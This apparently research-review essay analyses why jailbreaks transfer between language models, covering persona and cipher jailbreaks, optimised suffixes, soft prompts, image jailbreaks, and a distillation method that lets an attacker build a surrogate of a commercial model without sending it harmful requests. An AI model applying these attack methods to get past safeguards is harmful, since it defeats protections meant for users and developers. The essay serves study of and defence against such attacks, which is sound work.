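Attacks may instead transfer because models have similar gradients, which describe how a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* cites 2019 research on image classifiers that attributed transfer to the complexity of the models and the similarity of their gradients. Two models can have similar gradients without arranging their internal activations alike. If models with similar representations also tend to have similar gradients, the gradients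 could account for the transfer.

### Models that look alike but refuse differently

A member of the seminar audience raised the more basic objection that similarity on harmless prompts can't be enough to make two models respond alike to harmful ones. A Llama model will have almost the same representations of harmless prompts before and after refusal training, but it refuses harmful requests only after the training. The questioner suggested measuring similarity on harmful and borderline prompts instead.

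Angell replied that harmless prompts give a weaker measure of similarity for his purposes, so it is more impressive that the measure still correlates with transfer. He thought this implied that how the model represents text in general is related to jailbreaks. He accepted that someone could construct a counterexample, and said he and his colleagues had used so much data for that reason.

The reply has some force. If two models' handling of cookery questions helps to predict whether they share jailbreaks, that is surprising and needs explaining. But drawing more answers from the same 20 models only makes the correlation more precise. It can't answer the objection, which concerns a kind of pair that the sample didn't contain. All 20 models had received safety training, so the comparison never included two models with similar encodings and radically different refusal training. Attacks may have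 always transferred well between highly similar models in the sample only because those models had also received similar safety training.

The same objection applies even when both models refuse some requests. Suppose a developer trains two copies of one base model on different safety data, and only one dataset includes refusals of harmful role-play. The copies would probably represent harmless prompts similarly, but persona-style jailbreaks would work better on the copy that never saw those refusals. Researchers could test this by training such copies. If most jailbreaks that worked on one copy also worked on the other, the hypothesis of Angell and colleagues would have much stronger support.

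### Personas and ciphers

In the final version of their study, Angell and colleagues suggest that persona attacks transfer better than ciphers because attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models.

Some kinds of jailbreak may transfer more than others largely because they work more often. Suppose each persona works on a random 60% of models and each cipher on a random 10%. A persona that works on one model would then work on another 60% of the time, while a cipher would do so 10% of the time. Personas would transfer six times as often, even though success on one model would not make success on another any more likely. At the seminar, Angell said that personas were the most successful jailbreaks overall as well as the most transferable.

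He also gave an example of a cipher failing, in which a model given a request with the vowels removed didn't refuse, but misunderstood the request and gave an answer that was no use to an attacker. Such failures should become less common as models improve, so the poor transfer of ciphers among the smaller models of 2024 may be due more to weak reading ability than to quirks in their representations.

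A better test would calculate the correlation between similarity and transfer separately for each kind of jailbreak. If personas exploit shared representations and ciphers exploit quirks of individual models, similarity should predict transfer well for personas and poorly for ciphers. The comparison should leave out models that can't decode the cipher in a harmless request.

Angell's account of personas is closer to the surface-level explanation than the paper's wording suggests. He told the seminar that persona jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, a conflict Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. He also thought different jailbreaks probably exploit different weaknesses, which would explain why researchers have struggled to find a single mechanism.

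### Making two models more alike

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to increase similarity deliberately. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the answers of another (the teacher). The teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Training on harmless answers alone tends to make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so they also trained the student on 5,120 of its own refusals, ten for each of 512 harmful requests. The teacher never received a harmful request, so an attacker could use the same method on a commercial model without sending its developer anything suspicious.

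They did this with three pairs of models from different families. Similarity rose in all three:

| Teacher | Student | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Up by 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Up by 0.10 to 0.12 |

For the Gemma pair, the average number of shared neighbours rose from about 44 to about 59 out of 100. This is a large increase, since few of the original pairs scored above 0.5. Distilling one Llama model into another barely changed their similarity, perhaps because such models already share training data or were distilled from one another.

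The increases in similarity may be overstated, because the 10,000 Alpaca prompts used to measure it were apparently among the 52,000 Alpaca instructions on which the student was trained. Training may have made the two models' representations more similar on those prompts than on others. Measuring similarity on a different set of harmless prompts would show whether it did.

To measure transfer, Angell and colleagues took all the prompts that were strong on the student and averaged their success on the teacher. With a strength threshold τ, this is

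$$\text{transfer}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|A_\tau|} \sum_{p \in A_\tau} \delta_{\text{teacher}}(p), \qquad A_\tau = \{\, p : \mu_{\text{student}}(p) \ge \tau \,\}$$

where δ is the highest score among the teacher's ten answers. Unlike the AUROC, this does measure how well the attacks work on the target. They used thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9.

Transfer increased in all three pairs and at every threshold, with larger gains at higher thresholds. At the seminar, Angell described the gains as a little marginal, though they were larger for the biggest pair. He suspected that the student's size mattered more than the teacher's. Attacks optimised on the distilled students also transferred to the teachers better than attacks optimised on the original students.

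### What the distillation experiment changed

Angell and colleagues conclude that the student inherited the teacher's vulnerabilities, meaning it became vulnerable to prompts that work on the teacher. But transfer could also have increased because the student became resistant to prompts that don't work on the teacher. The set of 10,329 prompts was fixed and the teacher's parameters never changed, so no prompt became more effective against the teacher. The average could rise only because a different set of prompts was now strong on the student, and either change in the student could cause that.

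Suppose 1,000 prompts are strong on the student before distillation. Of these, 300 never work on the teacher, and the other 700 have an average success rate of 0.5 on it, so transfer is 0.35. If distillation makes the student resist the first 300 and changes nothing else, transfer rises to 0.5, even though the student has gained no new vulnerabilities.

Either case helps an attacker, because the student becomes a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses. But only new vulnerabilities would support the claim that the student inherited flaws. Counting the prompts that became strong on the student and those that stopped being strong would distinguish the two cases.

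Even if the student acquired new vulnerabilities, they might come from changes in its behaviour rather than in its representations. The student learns the teacher's style, its tendency to follow unusual instructions and its way of opening an answer, and any of these could affect which jailbreaks work. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes instead that attacks transfer through the inputs and outputs that models share.

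The timing gives some reason to doubt that similarity alone explains the transfer. In all three pairs, similarity rose sharply near the start of training and then levelled off. Transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. They may be right, but then similarity at that layer isn't a close measure of whatever makes jailbreaks transfer.

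Distilling one Llama model into another could help separate the two causes, because it changed the similarity of their representations very little. If transfer still increased, similar behaviour would be the better explanation. Another useful control would be to train the same student on answers from an unrelated third model. If its jailbreaks then also transferred better to the original teacher, the improvement would come from fine-tuning in general, not from becoming more like that teacher.

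Angell and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only three pairs, each for one pass through the data with one set of training settings. They also tested only one kind of optimised attack. The causal evidence is therefore much narrower than the comparison of 20 models.

### A student that inherited resistance

Distillation also made one student model safer in one respect. At the seminar, Angell described a widely shared persona-style jailbreak that had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B but worked poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began refusing this jailbreak too, although nobody had trained it to do so, and the jailbreak's average strength across the 313 requests fell sharply.

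This result concerned a single jailbreak, which Angell chose because it showed the largest gap between models, and he called it interesting mainly as a qualitative example. A listener asked whether the student had lost a vulnerability, learned a form of robustness from the teacher or merely changed as a side effect of more training. Angell said he didn't have enough evidence to tell.

The student's resistance could plausibly be a side effect of the refusals in its training data. It was trained on 5,120 of its own refusals of plainly harmful requests, which is a form of safety training even though none involved a jailbreak. Angell said that distillation without such refusals destroys the student's safety training, so the teacher's harmless answers could not have produced the resistance alone. Training Qwen on the same refusals and its own harmless answers, instead of Llama's, would show whether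 Llama's answers contributed to the resistance.

If Qwen did become more cautious after training on Llama's answers to harmless questions, it may have learned this from the text itself, since those answers may contain more warnings and hedges than Qwen's own. Angell compared the result to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on lists of numbers from a teacher that likes owls comes to like owls too. But answers in plain English can easily convey an assistant's attitude to risk, whereas the lists of numbers contain no visible trace of owls. Repeating the experiment without the cautious answers in the training data would test whether they caused the change.

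This one example could also account for part of the increase in transfer between Llama and Qwen. Before distillation, most of the 313 prompts that used this jailbreak would have counted as strong on Qwen, and few of them worked on Llama. Once Qwen resisted them, they were no longer included in the average, so the average would have risen. This would not explain the increase for the other two pairs, or the improvement in optimised attacks.

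The jailbreak also suggests that models in the same family do not share all their weaknesses. Angell recalled that it worked very well on between three and six of the 20 models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and, he thought, all three Gemma 2 models. If he is right, at least three of the other five Qwen models mostly resisted it, although the smallest of them may simply have been unable to give a useful answer. Different safety data would easily explain this pattern if developers trained some models against this well-known jailbreak and not others.

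### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Angell and colleagues connect their results to the broader Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. According to this hypothesis, models trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same representation of the world because they are all learning about one underlying reality. Huh and colleagues also developed the measure of similarity based on nearest neighbours.

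The theory predicts that larger models will have more similar representations. If it is right and jailbreaks exploit these shared representations, jailbreaks should transfer better as models improve. Angell sees the tighter relationship between similarity and transfer among models of at least 14 billion parameters as consistent with the theory, but the relationship could be tighter even if larger models were no more alike than smaller ones.

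Models from 2024 had also not converged very far on this measure. Few pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.5, and at that level two models still disagree about a third of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. Some of that disagreement may be trivial, since the hundredth-nearest prompt is often barely closer than the next. Still, the models could have differed considerably in how they encoded unusual inputs such as jailbreaks.

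Convergence also wouldn't by itself imply shared flaws. If models converge because they are learning what the world is like, they should converge mostly on what they get right. Convergence could explain jailbreaks only if the shared representation were also faulty in some consistent way, and neither the comparison of 20 models nor the distillation experiment tested whether it is.

Similar representations can also help jailbreaks transfer in a simpler way, by letting different models understand the same prompt, even when the flaw is in their safety training. Suppose clerks at two banks read the same forged letter, understand it perfectly and pay out the money, because both banks trained their staff to trust a familiar letterhead. The forgery works at both banks partly because the clerks share a language, since a clerk who couldn't read the letter would not have paid. But the fault is in the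 training, and the banks could solve the problem by changing it.

A persona-style jailbreak can make compliance look fitting only if the model understands the role or story, so models that interpret text in similar ways should respond to more of the same jailbreaks. The surface-level explanation would therefore also predict the correlation that Angell and colleagues found, as long as developers leave similar gaps in their safety training. Transfer can depend on similar representations even if the weakness that the jailbreak exploits is not in those representations.

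### How the claim has changed

In the conclusion of the June 2025 version, Angell and colleagues wrote that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in the representations that models compute, and not merely because safety training fails to generalise. In the abstract of the final version, they make the narrower claim that jailbreaks transfer between models because the models' representations are similar. The abstract doesn't repeat the claim that a flaw in those representations explains why jailbreaks succeed.

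The description of the distillation experiment also changed. The June version described greater similarity as "causally" improving transfer, while the final abstract describes it as "systematically" increasing transfer. The newer wording fits the evidence better because the experiment also changed the student's behaviour. The final abstract still presents transfer as a consequence of similar representations rather than a by-product of safety training. This goes further than the experiments can support, because both explanations predict the same correlation.

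The recommendation to put defence research into external safeguards appears in the June version but not in the final abstract. By February 2026, Angell was recommending several layers of defence, including removing harmful material from pretraining data, training the model further and using classifiers to check prompts and answers. He told the seminar that jailbreaks exploit the model's failure to generalise, and that he was working on training a model to respond to a request containing a jailbreak as it would to the same request without one.

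## Whether shared behaviour explains transfer as well

The distillation experiment of Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more alike in both representations and behaviour, so either change could have made jailbreaks transfer better. In October 2025, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed an explanation based on behaviour in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They propose that models trained on similar data with similar objectives learn similar functions from inputs to outputs. A prompt that gets a harmful answer from one model should then tend to get one from another, even if the two models' activations look nothing alike.

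### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

An input-space attack changes what the user sends, such as the wording of a prompt or the pixels of an image. A representation-space attack changes the model's activations directly, by adding a vector to them. Ordinary jailbreaks are input-space attacks, because a chat interface gives users no direct access to the activations. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machine can use both kinds of attack.

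Gupta and colleagues hypothesise that input-space attacks can transfer between models, while representation-space attacks generally transfer only if the models use similar internal coordinates. They support this with a proof about two very simple networks.

Suppose network A turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of H activations, then takes the dot product with a fixed vector w to get one number, such as a score for how willing it is to comply:

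$$f_A(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Network B transforms the same activations with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts its final step to compensate:

$$f_B(x) = (Q^{\top} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The two matrices cancel, so A and B give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore affects both in the same way.

Adding the same vector δ to each network's activations changes A's output by w · δ but B's by w · (Qδ), which is usually different. For example, suppose each network has two activations. If A encodes a prompt as (3, 1) and has w = (1, 0), its output is 3. B rotates both vectors by 90 degrees, to (−1, 3) and (0, 1), so its output is also 3. Adding (2, 0) to A's activations raises its output to 5, but adding it to B's gives (1, 3) and leaves the output at 3.

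To find out how much harm typically carries over, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The most damaging δ of a given length for A points along w. The transfer ratio R is the harm that this δ does to B, divided by the harm it does to A:

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. Because Q is random, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, and R has

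$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(R) = \frac{1}{H}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With H = 4,096, as in Llama 3 8B, the standard deviation of R is 1/64, or about 0.016, and its average size is √(2/(4,096π)), or about 0.012. The attack typically has about 1.2% as much effect on B as on A, and half the time it pushes B's score the wrong way. The chance that |R| reaches even 0.1 is less than three in a billion. (The typical size of R shrinks slowly as H grows, halving each time H quadruples. What falls exponentially is the chance of strong transfer.)

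The proof is much more informative about activations than about inputs, because two networks that agree on every input must also agree on adversarial ones. Real models agree only roughly, and mainly on text like their training data. An optimised suffix looks nothing like that text, so two models could behave alike on ordinary prompts and react differently to the suffix. Gupta and colleagues can explain why suffixes transfer only if the models' functions stay similar on very unusual inputs, which the proof assumes.

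### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues then tested the hypothesis on real networks, starting with ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. All ten were about 95% accurate. They searched for a single disturbance that would make a classifier mistake 20 pictures of one class for another chosen class. When they added the disturbance to the pixels, it worked about as well or slightly less well on other classifiers than on those it was made for. When they added it to the activations, it worked far less well on other classifiers. Disturbances at the first layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the networks had not diverged much by that layer.

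For language models, the team used soft prompts, which are vectors that an attacker inserts before the vectors for the user's words. These vectors don't have to correspond to real words. The team optimised soft prompts on eight models and tried each one on other models with the same number of activations per token, repeating every attack five times. The soft prompts often worked on the model they were made for, though results varied a lot between runs, and they almost never worked on a different model.

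Gupta and colleagues didn't compare soft prompts and text attacks under the same conditions. For evidence that text attacks transfer between language models, they relied on a 2023 experiment by Zou and colleagues, which used older models. The new experiment is good evidence that soft prompts don't transfer between independently developed models, but it can't show how much better a text attack would have done on the same eight models.

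Soft prompts did transfer consistently between closely related models, often with no loss of success. Gupta and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saving copies during training, which gave them 13 models to compare. These models' activations for the same text also pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 between independently developed models.

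Aligned coordinates are a natural explanation for the transfer, but the 13 models also had nearly identical parameters and probably behaved similarly. The final version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that aligning models' representation spaces restores transfer and calls this alignment the key mechanism.

### Why image jailbreaks failed to transfer

The account was originally meant to explain why jailbreak images rarely transfer between vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, even though text jailbreaks and attacks on image classifiers do transfer. In 2024, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested more than 40 of these models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They optimised images against single models and against groups of eight. Every image worked on the models it was made for, but almost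 none worked on any other model, even one with the same vision network or the same language model. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reported the same lack of transfer in models that instead process pictures and text together from the start.

Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between "highly similar" models, a term for which they had no mathematical definition. In one test, four models started from identical parameters and trained on overlapping data. An image made for one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original target. Further training of a single model also weakened the attack. An image made for the model after one pass through the data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the roughly 30% scored without an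 attack. Images optimised against eight models closely related to a target did transfer strongly to most targets.

Gupta and colleagues attribute these failures to how most of the models process images. A vision network turns the image into vectors, and a small connector converts them into vectors the language model can process alongside words. Each model learns its own connector, so the same change to the pixels reaches each language model as a different vector. On this view, a jailbreak image is effectively a representation-space attack.

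Two further experiments support this. In the first, which used no pictures, the researchers optimised text suffixes against pairs of vision-language models and tested them on 14 others. A single suffix's success rate ranged from 0 to 100% across the other models, and was often higher when the models shared a language model. Sharing a vision network made little difference. In the second, the researchers optimised attacks directly on the connector's output vectors, and those attacks did transfer. This suggests that the connectors caused the original failures.

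This classification is somewhat ad hoc. Pixels are inputs to both image classifiers and vision-language models, yet Gupta and colleagues count an attack on pixels as input-space for classifiers and representation-space for vision-language models. In the final version, they point out that text enters through a shared set of discrete tokens, while pictures pass through connectors specific to each model. But every language model also learns its own vectors for tokens. The important difference may be that language models learn from so much text that they come to treat it alike, while connectors learn from far fewer pictures and treat unusual ones differently. If so, image attacks fail to transfer because the models' functions differ on those images, which is the behavioural explanation.

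Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested another reason for the failures. A 20-token suffix has roughly 10^100 possible values, while one of their images had about 10^2,000,000, so a search can easily find an image that exploits quirks specific to the models it attacks. This would also explain why jailbreaking eight models at once was no harder than jailbreaking one.

More recent evidence favours this explanation. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports image attacks that do transfer, and attributes the earlier failures to overfitting to the attacked model. Mismatched connectors are therefore not a reliable barrier to image attacks, although the final version of Gupta and colleagues' paper suggests that mismatched internal parts serve as a natural defence. The mismatch may still make transfer harder, since a more constrained search could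 succeed by finding patterns that different connectors handle alike. It offers no protection against jailbreaks written in text.

### Two meanings of similarity

Gupta and colleagues found that jailbreaks can transfer between models with very different activations, while Angell and colleagues found that they transfer best between models with similar representations. The two groups measured different things, so their results need not conflict.

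Angell and colleagues measured neighbour overlap, which rotation doesn't affect. Rotating all of a model's activations changes every number in them but leaves the distances between prompts the same. Whether a soft prompt transfers depends on the directions themselves, which rotation changes. A network and a randomly rotated copy of it therefore look identical by one standard and almost unrelated by the other:

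| Comparison of a network with its rotated copy (H = 4,096) | Value |
|---|---|
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | 1 |
| Average cosine similarity of activations | About 0 |
| Harm to the copy from an input-space attack, relative to the original | 1 |
| Typical size of the effect on the copy of a representation-space attack, relative to the original | 0.012 |

Real language models show some of the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues also measured centred kernel alignment, which compares how two models relate each prompt to every other prompt and ignores rotation. Independently developed models scored from about 0.4 to 0.99, even though their cosine similarity was below 0.05. Many of them apparently arranged text in similar ways but in different coordinates. The highest scores may be inflated, because the formula in the paper omits the centring step. If the calculation also omitted it, a large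 component common to all of a model's activations would push the score towards 1.

Although the measurements are compatible, Angell and colleagues attribute transfer to shared representations, while Gupta and colleagues attribute it to shared functions. The rotation proof can't be used to determine which explanation is right, because its two networks share both the function and the arrangement of prompts. It shows only that transfer doesn't require matching coordinates, and Angell and colleagues never claimed that it did.

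The behavioural account also leaves open why the models are vulnerable in the first place, since either shared gaps in safety training or a shared flaw in encoding could make them behave similarly.

### Predicting susceptibility from a model's answers

If shared behaviour explains transfer, a model's answers might reveal its weaknesses without anyone looking inside it. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested a version of this idea on 82 models from 24 providers. They gave every model the same prompts and used a separate program to turn each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings got similar vectors. The distance between models i and j over m prompts is

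$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m} \lVert \mu_{iq} - \mu_{jq} \rVert^2}$$

where μ with subscripts i and q is the average vector for model i's answers to prompt q. If two models' answers to two prompts are 0.3 and 0.4 apart, the distance between the models is √((0.09 + 0.16)/2), or about 0.35. Helm and colleagues used these distances to place the models on an eight-dimensional map, which they call a behavioural geometry. They then predicted how often attacks would succeed on a new model from the known results for other models on the map.

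The map was most useful when they had very few answers from the new model. One test was to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models, where a perfect score is 1 and random guessing scores about 0.25. With five prompts, the map scored 0.67, while counting how many of the five attacks worked scored 0.59. With 50 prompts, the map scored 0.87 and a combination of the two methods scored 0.94, though the count alone was then nearly as good as the combination. Once it had five prompts, the combination also beat a prediction based on other models from the same provider, so the map reflected more than which company made a model.

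In Helm and colleagues' study, prompts labelled as harmless predicted attack success about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. This resembles Angell and colleagues' finding that similarity on harmless instructions predicts transfer. But Helm and colleagues took all their prompts from a collection of multi-turn attacks and had another language model sort them into categories, so some of the "harmless" prompts may have been closer to harmful than ordinary requests for recipes or poems are.

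The researchers also tested whether defences transfer between models. They chose the example of a refusal that best protected one model when placed before each prompt, then used it on other models. It worked better on models nearby on the map. Measured by a search for refusal phrases, the nearest model's defence reduced attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for a defence from the same provider. When a language model judged the responses instead, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. The defences also made models answer fewer harmless prompts. With their own best defence in place, models answered only 41% of them, down from 73%, according to the phrase search.

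These results don't make internal similarity redundant, because Helm and colleagues predicted how vulnerable each model is overall, not which jailbreaks two models share. If 40 of 100 jailbreaks work on one model and a different 40 work on another, the models are equally vulnerable, but no jailbreak transfers between them. Helm and colleagues also compared their method mainly with others based on answers or providers. Many of the 82 models are proprietary, so outsiders couldn't have measured their activations.

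Researchers could use the 20 open-weight models that Angell and colleagues studied to predict transfer between each pair from neighbour overlap, from the distance between the models' harmless answers, and from both together. If adding neighbour overlap did not improve on predictions from answer distance alone, there would be no practical reason to measure it when forecasting transfer. Neighbour overlap could still be part of the cause. Representations affect jailbreaks only by affecting what the model does, so a good enough measure of behaviour would predict transfer even if the representation-level explanation were correct.

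### Separating representations from behaviour

The best way to tell the two accounts apart would be to change models' representations while keeping their behaviour on ordinary prompts, including plain harmful requests, the same. Researchers should leave the models' responses to jailbreaks free to vary, because if the models behaved identically on every prompt, every text jailbreak would transfer by definition. Representations could then affect transfer by determining how each model extends its ordinary behaviour to unusual inputs.

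*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen and Marconato, 2025) proves that two models can give almost the same probabilities to outputs and still have dissimilar representations. The proof covers a family of models that includes language models. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, wider networks tended to have more similar representations, so large models that behave alike but have very different representations may be hard to produce in practice.

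Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, came close to the required experiment with small image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits and found that their internal features were strongly correlated, even when their parameters were far apart. They then trained new pairs with a penalty for correlated features. Attacks that changed the pixels transferred considerably less between these networks, while accuracy on normal images hardly changed. This reduction was smaller for stronger attacks.

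This is the best evidence that internal similarity has an effect of its own, though Wiedeman and Wang kept only accuracy constant. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes or be confident about different images, so the penalty may have changed the networks' behaviour on normal images in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Digit classifiers are also very different from chat models, which must both understand a request and decide whether to refuse it.

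For language models, researchers could train two students to match one teacher's output probabilities on the same harmless and plainly harmful prompts. They would reward one student for having the same nearest neighbours as the teacher and penalise the other for it. Before testing any jailbreaks, they would check that the students were equally capable and matched the teacher's answers equally well on new prompts. They would also need to measure neighbour overlap at several layers, because a student could avoid the penalty by rearranging its activations at one layer and undoing the change at the next.

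Neither Angell and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues ran this experiment. If shared representations cause transfer, jailbreaks made for the student whose representations have the same neighbours as the teacher's should work better on the teacher than jailbreaks made for the other student. If similar behaviour on ordinary prompts is enough for transfer, jailbreaks made for either student should work equally well on the teacher.

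## Why learned representations might be fragile

If jailbreaks transfer because models share representations, those representations must contain something an attacker can exploit. Most ideas about what this could be come from research on image classifiers. Changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier label a dog as a cat, and other classifiers often mislabel the altered picture too. Some researchers attribute these errors to fragile patterns in the training data, and others to the way networks pack many features into few dimensions.

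### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial images exploit patterns that help to classify pictures. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it learns any pattern that predicts the label, including ones too faint for people to see. An attacker can reverse these faint patterns by changing the image only slightly.

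They define a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker makes the worst change δ from an allowed set Δ:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

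As an invented example, suppose the shape of an animal's ears agrees with the label by 0.8 on average, and an attacker can lower this by at most 0.2. Ear shape is robust because it still scores 0.6 under attack. Suppose also that a fur texture agrees by 0.3 and the attacker can lower this by 0.5. The texture then scores −0.2 under attack and indicates the wrong class, but ordinary training uses both features.

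To show that such fragile features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that an existing classifier put it in a different class, then labelled the picture with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
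|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Each altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Each class altered towards one fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the version with fixed wrong classes, every dog might be labelled "cat", for example. A classifier that relied on the visible features would then learn to call anything resembling a dog a cat, which is wrong on the test pictures. The new classifier was still right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, so it had apparently learned from the invisible changes.

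In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features used by a classifier they had trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust classifier, so the vulnerability depended on the data as well as the training method.

On this account, attacks transfer because two networks that learn from similar data will probably pick up the same fragile features, and an attack on those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on mislabelled pictures made with one classifier. The classifier's adversarial images most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from those pictures.

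### Features or bugs

In a published reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that the altered pictures also contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. When the target classes were random, these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. In another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on the original test. A classifier's mistakes evidently carry information about what it has learned, as a teacher model's answers do in distillation. Good accuracy after training on mislabelled pictures is therefore weaker evidence for fragile features than it first appears.

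In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial images that exploit no useful feature. At each step, the search changed the image to push one network towards the wrong class and ten other networks towards the right one. The resulting images fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8%, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for images from an ordinary search. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with the new images, the classifier scored 2.5% on the original test, far worse than guessing.

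Nakkiran also showed that training can create a weakness that the data don't require. The task was to tell black pictures (pixel value −1) from white ones (+1), with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, gave a different answer on almost all test pictures after changes of only 0.01. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

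Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed all adversarial images exploit useful features. They added that Nakkiran's images supported their account of transfer, because a new classifier learned nothing useful from those images and was not fooled by them either.

If language models work similarly, a suffix that transfers between two models exploits patterns that both learned because those patterns help predict text, while a suffix that works on only one model exploits an accident of that model's training. This could explain why a meaningless string pushes two models in the same direction, which a shared gap in safety data can't explain. The fault would then lie in pretraining, because next-token prediction rewards any pattern that improves predictions, even a fragile one.

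### Superposition and interference

Ilyas and colleagues explain which patterns a network learns but not how it stores them. Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. In this theory, a feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and the network gives each one a direction in activation space. The activations h are the sum of these directions f, each multiplied by the strength a of its feature:

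$$h = \sum_i a_i f_i$$

A layer with 4,096 activations has room for 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If the network stores more features than that, some directions have to overlap, which causes interference. When every direction has length 1, reading feature j from the activations gives

$$f_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The first term is the feature's true strength and the rest is interference. An ordinary input contains only a few of the many possible features, so the interference is usually small, and the network can learn to ignore readings below a threshold. An attacker can push a reading above the threshold by making many small contributions add up.

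Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1. Each adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the target's reading, so together they add 1.0. If the attacker raised some features and lowered others at random, most of the contributions would cancel, typically leaving about 0.1. This may be one reason an optimised suffix works when random text doesn't.

By the same arithmetic, if the 100 directions are at right angles to one another, raising them all by 0.1 adds exactly the target feature's direction to the activations. This is worse than a misleading reading, because the later layers receive the same vector they would if the target feature were present, and no safety training of those layers could teach them the difference. The representation-level explanation of jailbreaks depends on failures of this kind.

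How much interference helps an attacker depends on what limits the attack. If each feature can change by at most 0.1, using the 100 overlaps is ten times as effective as changing the target feature directly. But if the limit is on the total length of the change, which is √(100 × 0.1²) = 1 here, the attacker could get the same increase of 1.0 by changing the target directly. Combining both routes within that limit would raise the reading by only about 1.41. Interference is most useful when the attacker can't change the target feature openly, as when a prompt has to appear harmless while asking for something harmful.

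### Evidence from toy models and an image classifier

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first linked superposition to adversarial attacks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress a set of known features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small changes in the input, and the vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to guess how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, because other theories already explained them without it.

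In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended these experiments to networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features lead a network to use more superposition because they seldom interfere with one another. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to changes one-tenth the size of an average input, except for a dip in vulnerability where the networks stored features in opposite pairs.

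Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect by training new networks on an even mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. This training made the networks more robust and reduced superposition. In one pair that they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. The robust networks were also less vulnerable than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

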